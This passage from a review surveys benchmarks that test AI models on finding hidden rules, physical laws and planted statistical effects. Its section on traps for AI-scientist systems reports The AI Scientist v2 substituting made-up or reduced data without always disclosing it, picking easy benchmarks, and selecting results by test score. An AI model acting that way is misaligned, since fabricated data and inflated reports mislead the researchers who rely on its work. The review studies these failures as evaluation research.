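Jhaveri and colleagues' results also bear on a 2025 paper by Jin, Luo and colleagues, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. Jin and colleagues gave models short records of play from altered versions of chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and asked for the rules. Most models recovered more than 90% of the ordinary rules, but on unusual ones, models that reason at length did worse than those that answer directly. For one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues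 suggest that each step of reasoning can correct an error or introduce one, and that accuracy therefore falls once the reasoning passes a certain length.

However, the comparison was between different models, and three of the four reasoning models were small. Two had 32 billion parameters, and the third was Grok-3-Mini. GPT-4o was both one of the models tested and the judge of whether a stated rule was correct. Jhaveri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same three Qwen3 models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the success rate from 6% to 21% for the smallest model, from 23% to 34% for the middle one and from 33% to 41% for the largest.

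Reasoning models also generally did better in FalsifyBench, although two small ones, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every model without extended reasoning. The claim therefore does not hold in general for newer models. It may still hold for small models, or when the player must work from a fixed record and cannot run tests, a setting that neither of the later studies used.

The Qwen3 results also complicate the case against positive tests. All three models made a larger share of positive tests with reasoning on than with it off, yet they found more rules. Evidently, a model can make up for choosing worse tests by making better use of the results.

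### Choosing informative tests

ZendoWorld directly measures how a player chooses questions. The player starts with one scene that fits the rule and one that doesn't, then proposes new scenes and predicts whether each will fit. A correct prediction earns the right to guess the rule. After a wrong guess, the program returns a counterexample, a scene that fits the guess or the true rule but not both. The game ends when the player finds the rule or uses up its 30 examples.

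An agent built on GPT-5-mini, which looked at the images and chose its own scenes, won 44.5% of games across 22 rules. The same agent won 45.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.2% with Claude Opus 4.8. A program with access to the formal rule language and a vision system trained on the scenes won 95.5%, failing only on the one rule that the language could not express. Seven of the ten people who tried that rule found it. On six of the rules, people won 73.3% of games and the GPT-5-mini agent won 40%.

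Part of the difficulty was seeing the scenes. When the agents received exact text descriptions instead of images, the GPT-5-mini agent's win rate rose to 57.6%. But even with text, the language-model agents proposed scenes that carried little information, less than scenes drawn at random. For two of the three agents, the expected information gain was close to zero after about ten examples. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* reported a similar result for GPT-4 Turbo, which was good at suggesting rules but did not consistently beat random guessing at suggesting experiments.

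Correct predictions are a poor sign of progress in such a game, because the most informative test is one whose result the player can't predict better than chance. In ZendoWorld, the agent with the highest prediction accuracy, 75.2%, won the fewest games, 13.6%. People predicted only 53.9% of their scenes correctly. ZendoWorld allows a guess at the rule only after a correct prediction, which rewards players for proposing scenes they already understand. A designer who wants to encourage good experiments could allow guesses regardless of whether the prediction was correct.

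### Finding a rule and using it

A player may fail such a game because it never finds the rule, or because it knows the rule but can't follow it. Ning and colleagues separated these causes by telling the players the rules. In their environment, Witness, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. When the environment rejects a path, it highlights the offending cells, which gives the player more information than a rejection alone.

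The score for a solved level is the squared ratio of the number of actions people needed to the number the player used, capped slightly above 1. A player that needs twice as many actions as people scores 0.25. Ning and colleagues ran eight games five times each under three conditions and scored the first five levels. The prompt stated the rules in one condition, gave general advice of the same length in another, and included neither in the third.

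| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

When told the rules, Opus 5 solved all five levels in all 40 runs and scored 34 points higher than it did with general advice. On these levels, it lacked little besides knowledge of the rules. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, gained one point over general advice, so finding the rules was not its main problem. Both models ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have hurt Qwen's planning. The first five levels use small grids, so Opus 5's near-perfect score does not mean that it could solve levels with larger grids if it knew the rules.

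Claude Fable 5, the best of 18 models, solved 24% of the levels across 17 private 20-level games. The figure is low partly because a game ends at the first unsolved level, and all later levels count as unsolved.

Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model, keeps its notes and sends its moves to the game. On the private games, Opus 5 scored 30.6 with the standard Witness harness, 11.3 with a minimal one and 68.1 with Prime-Agent, a harness that lets the model write and run code. With Prime-Agent, even Qwen3.8-27B scored 26.6, above Claude Opus 4.8's 22.8 with the standard harness. When Ning and colleagues counted only levels where the model had produced the winning moves without code, Opus 5's Prime-Agent score fell from 68.1 to 4.4, so most of its success came from programs that searched for or generated paths.

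### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over harnesses

The same issue led to a public disagreement over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. People built its games by hand, whereas a program generates most of the games in Witness. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out both the rules and the goal. According to the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games. The score uses the same measure of efficiency as Witness, so a score of 30% does not mean that a model solved 30% of the games.

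When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model in the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The April revision gave 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

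OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes a little too far, since a harness that manages memory still needs a model that can find the rules. But the 99.9% cannot be used to rank Astra against Opus 5 unless Opus 5 gets an equally well-fitted harness, which the Witness results suggest could make a large difference. The 62.7% is itself a high score, roughly what a player would get by solving every level with about 26% more actions than the human reference.

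Handmade games take a lot of work to replace once developers have studied them. Ning and colleagues note that Prime-Agent reached 95% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, which anyone can use to tune a harness. The Foundation uses private games for its verified scores. Witness also has private games, and its designers can generate new ones when the old ones leak.

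## Simulated worlds for testing scientific discovery

In most hidden-rule games, each test returns only a "yes" or a "no". A simulated world returns measurements, so the hidden rule can be a scientific law and the player has to find a formula. To build such a test, a designer does four things:

1. Write a law, such as a force that weakens with the cube of the distance, and keep it secret.
2. Put a simulator that follows the law behind an interface, through which an AI agent can set up experiments and read the results.
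3. Limit the number of experiments.
4. Compare the law that the agent submits with the planted one.

As in the games, the agent chooses its own tests instead of receiving a fixed dataset, and it learns most from tests for which the remaining candidate laws predict different results.

An early simulated world for language models was DiscoveryWorld (2024), a text-based simulator with 120 scientific tasks. It graded an agent's explanation separately from whether the agent had completed the task, according to Wiemann, Smith and colleagues in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026). *DiscoverPhysics* also grades the two separately but focuses on finding laws of motion.

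### One world from first experiment to final score

DiscoverPhysics has 22 simulated worlds. In the one called "oscillator", particle 1 stays at the origin and alternately attracts and repels particle 2. At time t and distance r, particle 2 accelerates towards particle 1 by about

0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2) / r,

where p₁ is the strength of the source and p₂ is the inertia of particle 2. The force attracts at first, vanishes at t = 1, repels most strongly at t = 2 and returns to full attraction at t = 4.

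The agent knows only that physics may differ from our own. It has up to 16 rounds. In each round it can choose p₁, p₂, the starting position and velocity of particle 2, and the times at which to measure. The simulator returns positions and velocities, with some random noise. The agent can also propose a formula and have a program fit the constants to the data so far.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a broad sweep and noticed that the particle's velocity swung back and forth. It measured over much longer times in the second round, concluded in the third that the force depended on time, and submitted the correct law in the fourth. With a different random seed, the same model guessed from the early measurements that the force was a 1/r attraction that didn't change over time, then measured over shorter and shorter times. It submitted the wrong law in the fifth round, with 11 rounds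 unused. The force changes by only about 1% in the first tenth of a time unit, so experiments that short could hardly have exposed the mistake.

GPT-5.5 also solved this world. It submitted a Python function that predicts the particle's motion and a short explanation of the 1/r force, the roles of p₁ and p₂, and the cycle of four time units. The scoring program compared the function's predictions with noise-free trajectories that GPT-5.5 had not seen, and the error was zero to four decimal places. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the explanation against a human-written rubric and gave it 10 out of 10.

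A run passes only if the mean squared error, divided by the variance of the test trajectories, is below 0.1 and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

### Changing physics so that recall does not help

A language model has read about Newton's law of gravitation many times, so it could submit that law without doing any experiments. The usual protection is to change the law. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) starts from 12 known laws and alters their operators or exponents. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and the gravitational constant would then get new units to keep the equation consistent. Easy laws are one or two changes away from the original, and each step up, to medium and then hard, adds one or two more.

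NewtonBench has 108 altered laws and places each in three settings, for 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent sets the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and observes the force. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent sees only the system's outputs, such as the motion of an orbiting body. The agent receives the system's other equations and must use them to isolate the unknown law.

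Recall still helps here, but it isn't enough. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the agent starts each task with the relevant variables already identified. A model that can recall the original law can also use it as a template and try nearby variants.

DiscoverPhysics changes the structure of the world instead. One world has 30 fixed particles of three hidden kinds, one of which repels. Another adds 10 invisible particles to 20 visible ones, and a third has an extra dimension that makes the force follow different laws at short and long distances. An agent that tries only variants of a familiar formula will miss all of these. The set is small because someone has to design each world and write its rubric by hand. Wiemann and colleagues hold back 11 of the 22 worlds so that developers cannot train on them.

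Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, also do not tell the agent that there is something to explain. Their framework, LongChang, simulates a room of balls and boxes that the agent can push, throw, hold and combine with devices it designs. Each of 14 scenes changes one physical law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another, a ball is driven north except for a short pause after a push. The prompt asks the agent only to explore freely and report what it learns.

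A fifteenth scene follows ordinary physics and serves as a control, much like the unanswerable questions in Bentham and Srikumar's simulated projects. Without it, a model that reported an anomaly in every scene would appear better at detecting them than it was. Twelve models produced 36 reports on this scene, and the judge rejected 13 for false or unsupported claims. In one, DeepSeek-Flash inferred that a decorative grey tile had lower friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push.

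*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) controls how much prior knowledge the agent receives about a physics problem. ChemWorld (2026) simulates chemical procedures, and its designers can change the hidden laws without changing the visible experimental conditions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) pairs invented laws with data from ongoing research.

### How much a model can predict without any data

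A designer can measure recall by asking the agent for the law before it has seen any data. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 sets of relations from the history of science and 24 from papers published between April and September 2026, and pairs each set with an altered version that has the same inputs and interface. The models worked with no observations, a fixed set of observations, or experiments of their own choice.

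With no observations, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average prediction score of 0.66 on the historical laws, 0.30 on the recent ones and 0.09 on altered versions of the recent ones. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a predictor whose average error equals the allowed tolerance scores 0.5. Prior knowledge therefore helps a lot with the historical laws, and altering a recent law removes most of the benefit of prior knowledge.

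Observations helped much more with the historical laws than with the altered ones. Given four preset observations, the nine models found the exact formula in 18% to 67% of attempts on the historical laws, but in none on the altered versions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones.

Another part of the study shows that this explanation is incomplete. When the models received a formula that combined both candidate laws and only had to decide which one held, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 98.3% of attempts on the original historical laws and 96.7% on the altered ones. It evidently had little trouble identifying an unfamiliar law when the formula was provided. Finding such a law from four observations is a different problem, and the alterations can make it harder by adding nonlinear terms and interactions. Familiarity may matter more for weaker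 models, since GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on the same choice fell from 90% on the original laws to 40% on the altered ones.

### Three scoring rules and where they disagree

NewtonBench scores submissions mainly by symbolic equivalence, meaning whether the submitted formula has the same mathematical form as the planted one. This measure ignores the values of constants, because an agent can rarely determine them exactly from data. A formula can therefore be correct in form and still predict badly. In the paper's illustration, a submission gets full marks for symbolic accuracy despite a logarithmic error of 1.16, which means that its predictions for large quantities are typically off by a factor of about three.

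A model can also predict well without recovering the planted law. On the historical laws where Zhao and colleagues supplied the combined formula and four observations, GPT-6 Astra's average prediction score was 1.000 to three decimals, but only 81.7% of its attempts met the strict standard, which also requires an exact match with the planted expression. Zhao and colleagues observed that strong models tend to fit polynomials. A polynomial can follow a curve closely over the tested range without resembling the law behind it, but it will usually predict poorly outside that range.

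Scoring predictions on unseen cases avoids arguments about the form of a proposed law. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) takes this approach, testing forecasts of experiments that the agent did not run. But an agent can find the right law and still predict badly. In a DiscoverPhysics world with an inverse-square force, four out of five GPT-5.5 runs identified the force correctly but failed because one test case sent a particle straight through the source, where the force becomes infinite, and the submitted programs handled the close approach badly. In one run, the simulated particle flew off to a position of −252.

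Grading written explanations can give a model credit for the right idea in cases like this, but it can also give credit to a theory that predicts very poorly. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments on altered versions of recent laws, its explanations scored 0.815 out of 1 on average and its predictions scored 0.060.

DiscoverPhysics requires both a good prediction and a good explanation, which guards against each of these failures but also rejects some runs that were largely right. The table gives results for the five models that did best over five attempts.

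| Model | Explanation score | Normalised error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |

Four of the 11 models passed no world. GPT-5.5 was the best predictor and Opus 4.7 the best explainer, although their explanation scores are too close to distinguish, given a standard error of 0.03 on each. The pass rates are better evidence that a model can be better at predicting without being better at explaining. GPT-5.5 met the prediction threshold in 35 of 55 runs on the 11 public worlds and Opus 4.7 in 25, but Opus 4.7 passed more of the full set when explanations also counted.

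### When a language model grades the explanation

As in the hidden-rule games, a judge has to decide whether an answer in ordinary words matches the planted one. In these benchmarks, the judge is usually another language model.

One DiscoverPhysics world has a force derived from a fractional Laplacian, an operator that changes how a force weakens with distance. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law with a fitted constant of 0.17. Its mean squared error on unseen trajectories was only 0.0005, but the judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10, saying it described a standard law and missed the fractional operator. In two dimensions, though, the standard law is a 1/r force, as the same judge noted when grading a run in another world. A fractional operator of order one half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. If this world uses that order, as the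 small error suggests, the model found the right force and lost half the marks for not naming its mathematical origin.

The judge's scores did not always follow its rubric either. In a world where the force fades exponentially beyond a certain distance, an answer that recognises a static attraction but treats it as a generic power law should get 4 to 6 points. DeepSeek-R1 gave such an answer but received only 3 points.

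A judge may also favour models from its own company. Wiemann and colleagues argue that their judge, a Claude model, did not do so in any simple way, since it rated GPT-5.5's explanations above those of Claude Opus 4.7 when the agents had two, four or eight rounds. LongChang gives more reason for concern. Its judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, decides whether a report states the law correctly and whether the recorded experiments support every claim. It found adequate support in 97.6% of GPT-6 Astra's reports on altered scenes and 38.1% of GPT-5.6 Luna's, but in no more than 19% for any model from another company.

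Those models may have made more careless claims. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, close to Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the check for support. As a result, only Astra had a discovery rate above zero, at 16.7%. Because the framework uses no human annotation, nobody can tell how much of this difference comes from the judge. Having physicists grade a sample of reports would help settle this.

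Language models are safer to rely on for narrower questions. Zheng and colleagues also use one, but only to decide whether two formulas are equivalent, and its verdicts agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time.

### Which settings changed the results most

Hidden causes hurt the agents' performance most. On four of the 11 public DiscoverPhysics worlds, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 met the prediction threshold in any run. In the world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agents assigned every particle the same strength in all ten attempts. In the world with invisible particles, no agent proposed a hidden source in any attempt. Sometimes the agent's own data contained the evidence. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

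The complexity of the law and of the surrounding system also matters, especially in combination. NewtonBench reports these symbolic accuracies, in percent, for four models from 2025 working without code.

| Model | Easy law alone | Hard law alone | Easy law in complex system | Hard law in complex system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 |
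| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 |

The four models score almost the same on easy laws, but GPT-5 scores higher than the rest when a hard law is placed in a complex system. Varying only law difficulty or only system complexity would have shown a much smaller gap for most of these models. Averaged over all settings, GPT-5 scored 75.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4%. Later models probably score higher.

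Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, ran three newer models on NewtonBench with software that tracks each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. With the same number of experiments, the software raised accuracy by up to 19.9% relative to the best alternative method. When one of the models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed, the most common problem was that it made claims its own data did not support. In about a quarter of its failures, it kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it.

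The effect of noise depends on the world and on the scoring rule. Zheng and colleagues tested noise only with GPT-5-mini. Even their lowest noise level, 0.0001, reduced its symbolic accuracy by 12% to 16%, and accuracy kept falling as they raised the noise to 0.1. Prediction error stayed fairly stable because the submitted formulas still fitted the data, even as more of them had the wrong form. In DiscoverPhysics, explanation scores collapsed above 20% noise in a world with two particles. In a world with 26 particles, Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50% noise because it identified the noise and planned experiments to reduce its effect.

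Allowing more rounds or turns helps only an agent that uses them. Opus 4.7 improved steadily as Wiemann and colleagues raised the limit from two rounds to 16, while GPT-5.5's pass rate hardly changed after four. In LongChang, GPT-6 Astra stopped after about 40 turns whether the limit was 100 or 500, and made no more discoveries with the higher limit. Telling it to look for an altered law and giving it a clue about that law raised its discovery rate from 16.7% to 28.6%. Preventing it from building devices lowered the rate to 4.8%.

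Choosing experiments can even be a disadvantage when a model can make only a few observations. With eight preset observations, GPT-6 Astra predicted 65.3% of SciGame's altered recent laws within tolerance. When it chose its own experiments, it had solved only 30.6% after eight steps. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents that chose their own experiments, since they had no fixed limit to plan for and many were still investigating.

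Access to code had mixed effects in NewtonBench. It raised GPT-4.1's average from 5.8% to 18.9%, but lowered GPT-5's slightly, to 73.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models use code for arithmetic they would otherwise get wrong, while stronger ones use it to fit formulas and settle too early on one that is good enough. They call this evidence suggestive, since it rests partly on counting words such as "alternatively" and "verify" in the models' reasoning.

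## Datasets with effects planted in them

Most data analysis starts from an existing dataset, whereas an agent in a simulated world can choose its own experiments. The analyst must work out what, if anything, the dataset shows. To test this skill, a designer plants an effect in a dataset, such as a difference between two groups, and asks an analyst or an AI agent what the data show.

Ordinary datasets make poor tests because nobody knows the correct answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents built on four language models three real datasets, each with a hypothesis to test. In about 5,000 runs, the agents often drew opposite conclusions from the same data, even when an AI auditor had approved their methods. Agents encouraged to look for a favourable analysis supported the hypothesis more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage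 points depending on the dataset. Human analysts had also disagreed about one of the datasets, which came from a 2018 study of whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. In that study, 20 of 29 research teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Such a conflict is easy to produce on purpose. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in an American health survey and another to find none. Both succeeded with defensible methods. Without a known truth, an examiner can measure how much analysts disagree but cannot tell which of them is right.

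### Two ways to plant an effect

The designer can write the whole data-generating process, a program that draws every variable. The program might assign 100 people to a treatment group and 100 to a control group, then draw each person's score from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The mean is 53 for the treatment group and 50 for the control group, so the planted effect is 3 points, or 0.3 standard deviations.

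The alternative is to insert a known effect into real data, which keeps the odd distributions and tangled correlations that simulations tend to lack. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, kept the real predictors and replaced the outcome. They fitted an ordinary regression to the data, took its predictions Ŷ as the signal, and added random noise with standard deviation

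σ = SD(Ŷ) × √((1 − p)/p),

where p is the share of the new outcome's variance that the signal explains. If p is 10%, the noise has three times the standard deviation of the signal, and if p is 1%, about ten times.

A simple way to plant an effect is to add 3 points to the real scores of one group. But if the groups already differed, the designer knows how much the effect changed but not its total size. Assigning people to the groups at random before adding the points avoids this problem.

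### The planted truth and what the data can support

In the example with 100 people per group, the effect exists, but an analyst sees only a sample. The difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.141 standard deviations. At the usual 5% level, the difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.141, or about 0.277. Since the observed difference varies around 0.3, it exceeds this threshold only about 56% of the time. This probability is called the power of the test. In the other 44% of datasets, an analyst who does everything right finds no significant difference.

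If every dataset contains an effect, a careful analyst who misses it 44 times in 100 scores 56%, while an agent that always reports an effect scores 100%. The test therefore also needs planted nulls, which are datasets made the same way but with no effect. If half the datasets are nulls, the agent that always reports an effect scores 50%, and the careful analyst, who wrongly reports an effect in 5% of the nulls, scores about 76%. No agent should be expected to score 100% on this test.

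The designer can allow for limited power in several ways. One is to use more data. About 175 people per group raise the power to 80%, and about 290 raise it to 95%. Another is to run the correct analysis on each dataset and use its result as the answer key. A designer who wants to keep the small samples can generate hundreds of datasets from different seeds and compare the agent's rates of "yes" with those of a correct analysis, which would be 56% on datasets with the effect and 5% on those without it. If an agent with only the two groups' scores found the effect in 80% of the datasets that have it, it must be using a leak in the generator or a looser standard of evidence, not analyzing the data better. A looser standard would also produce extra false alarms on the datasets without the effect.

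Only observed differences above 0.277 count as significant, so the significant ones average about 0.40, a third more than the planted effect of 0.3. An agent that reports a figure like this may not have made a mistake. It would be fairer to ask the agent for a 95% confidence interval and check, over many datasets, whether about 95% of the intervals contain 0.3.

### InfiniteScienceGym

InfiniteScienceGym, Bentham and Srikumar's generator of simulated research projects, uses an answer key that depends on the dataset. A seed selects one of 780 scientific subfields. A small language model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, then writes a project plan, a folder structure and a Python function for each dependent variable. In one project on making ethanol from yeast, the function for glucose consumption multiplies the rate by 1.5 in the early growth phase and 0.3 in the late one, then adds noise. The program turns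 each file's path into a second seed and uses it to generate the rows, so it can recreate any file when an agent opens it, without storing the data.

The question generator computes its answers from these rows. One kind of question specifies a file, a statistical test and a significance level, and asks whether the test rejects the hypothesis of no relationship. The correct answer is the result of that test on that file, regardless of the function that generated the data, so low power is no longer a problem. The task is also easier in one respect, because the agent doesn't have to choose the analysis, and that choice is where Bertran and colleagues' agents diverged.

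Bentham and Srikumar sampled 500 of the 15,988 questions about the first 500 projects. Of the sampled questions, 361 had answers and 139 did not. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original questions and on versions that three language models reworded. The last row gives the percentage of 50 reworded questions that kept their meaning, according to a manual check.

| Model tested | Original | Reworded by GPT-OSS 20B | Reworded by Gemma 3 27B | Reworded by Qwen3 4B |
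|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 39.1 | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7 | 41.9 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29.7 | 30.0 | 26.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.5 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 25.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.2 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 22.2 |
| Same meaning | – | 96 | 62 | 78 |

The large drops in score come from questions reworded by the two models that often changed the question itself. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 15 points on their versions but less than two on GPT-OSS 20B's, so natural wording in itself seems to lower the strongest models' scores only slightly.

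A program that answered "not possible" to every question would score 27.8%, since 139 of the 500 questions have no answer. The three open models did no better than this, allowing for a margin of about four points either way on a test of this size. Unlike that program, they rarely declined to answer, and they were usually right when they did.

Bentham and Srikumar describe unanswerable questions as a major weakness of the models, which is clearly true of the open models. But GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 recognised 80% to 83% of the unanswerable questions, and a similar share of their refusals were correct. If those rates hold for the original wording, GPT-5.4 answered about 37% of the answerable questions correctly, so it lost far more points by computing wrong answers than by failing to decline. A manual review of 100 errors per model found that all the models struggled to select the right files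 and rows. GPT-5.4 used the fewest tokens per question, about 24,000, because it usually analysed files with code instead of reading them in full. When asked how many rows a file had, it ran a short program and got 163, while Gemma read the file and answered 157.

The unanswerable questions are also fairly simple, such as a request for the median of a variable that has none. The paper also lists low statistical power and hidden confounders as reasons a question might be unanswerable, but it acknowledges that its definition doesn't cover all the uncertainty in real research.

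The 19 experts who found these projects plausible covered only six of the 22 fields, and each looked at three projects. Their typical rating was significantly better than neutral on each of six questions, which is a low bar. Experts who browse a project may also miss regularities that a model could learn from thousands of projects.

### Comparing real data with data stripped of signal

A planted null is useful even when the real answer is unknown. Rewolinski and colleagues took 11 real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and made a null version of each by shuffling every column separately. Each column keeps its values, but any relationship that remains between columns is due to chance. An agent that gives similar answers on the real and the shuffled data is not responding to the evidence.

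The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 for a strong "no" to 100 for a strong "yes". It analysed each version 100 times, with changes that should not affect the answer, such as irrelevant extra columns or a sentence saying that the user expects a "yes". Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check measures the area shared by the distributions of answers on the real and the null data,

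OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx,

which is 0 if the distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. For the remaining dataset, on whether smaller classes go with better school results, the agent's average answer was 55.8, a weak "yes", but its overlap with the null was too high, at 0.28. A dataset on gender and mortgage approval had a slightly lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks with an overlap of 0.10. For each of the 11 datasets, at least one run on the real data gave a "yes", so a user who asked only once could have received that answer for any of them.

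The agent sometimes gave a confident "yes" on the shuffled data. Asked whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, it obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which give no evidence of a relationship, but answered 80. In another run, it tested whether age, sex and help from others affect how fast chimpanzees crack nuts. Only sex was significant, and it answered 60. The p-value for sex was correct, but the agent treated it as if it came from the only test. With three independent tests at the 5% level, at least one will be significant in about 14% of null datasets.

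Rewolinski and colleagues validated the checks on their planted outcomes, with a signal that explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variance. Answers generally became more positive as the signal grew, except on two questions where the planted relationship ran opposite to the one in the question. However, the same share of variance is easier to detect in a larger dataset. In an ordinary regression, a single predictor that explains 1% of the variance is significant about 15% of the time with 84 cases and 97% of the time with 1,430, the sizes of two of these datasets. Setting the statistical power instead of the share of variance would make difficulty comparable across datasets.

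An agent that passes both checks is responding consistently to something in the data, but its conclusion may still be false, because an agent that overlooks a confounder will do so every time. Shuffling every column also destroys the relationships among the predictors, which may make shuffled data easier to recognise as null than a real dataset with no effect. Users can't replace the checks by asking an agent how stable a conclusion is. On null data, a supervising agent's estimates correlated at only 0.18 with what happened in the other runs.

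### Traps for AI-scientist systems

Some AI systems run a research project from the idea to the written paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) planted opportunities for bad practice in tasks for two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented the research topic so that neither system could have read about it. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether to accept or reject it. The systems had to develop a method that learns to classify the rows.

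One trap tested whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks. They could pick four of 20 datasets with uninformative names, and were shown the best previous score on each, which was higher for easier datasets. With these scores visible, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices were from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18.0% without them. Agent Laboratory showed no such preference, and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

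Another trap used planted noise to detect peeking at the test answers. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%. A score far above this limit would suggest that the system had seen the flipped labels. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs, but because it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or made-up data, not because it had seen the labels. Its papers did not always disclose the replacement. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, with 71% against 70%, after testing on only part of the data. That could easily be luck, since a perfect method's score on 1,000 items would typically vary by more than a point.

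Luo and colleagues also gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the noise so that scores would look worse on one than on the other. They found no sign that the systems picked the measure with the better scores. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures, and The AI Scientist v2 often used its own measures instead.

The systems failed most clearly when deciding which result to report. A sound procedure chooses between methods by their scores on training and validation data and uses the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on all scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The table shows how often each system chose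 that candidate, and how often it chose the one with the best training and validation scores, over 200 trials.

| System | Best, original | Best, reversed | Worst, original | Worst, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The only changes to the candidates were in numbers that the systems should have ignored. Choosing by test score inflates the published result, much as reporting only the best of several significance tests does.

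A reader of the finished papers would probably miss these faults. A language model asked whether a project contained one of the four faults was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code it was right 74.0% of the time, although it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Both systems date from 2025 and used older models, so the rates probably don't describe current systems, but the traps would work on any system whose logs the examiner can read.

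### How variances reveal the answer in simulated causal data

Simulated data can also reveal the planted truth through a pattern the designer didn't intend. The best-studied case comes from causal discovery, which tries to infer from a table of measurements which variables cause which. Researchers usually test their methods on simulated data because the true causes in real data are rarely known. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that sorting the variables by variance can recover most of the causal order in the common simulations.

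Suppose that A causes B and B causes C, with independent noise terms N that each have variance 1:

A = N₁, B = A + N₂, C = B + N₃.

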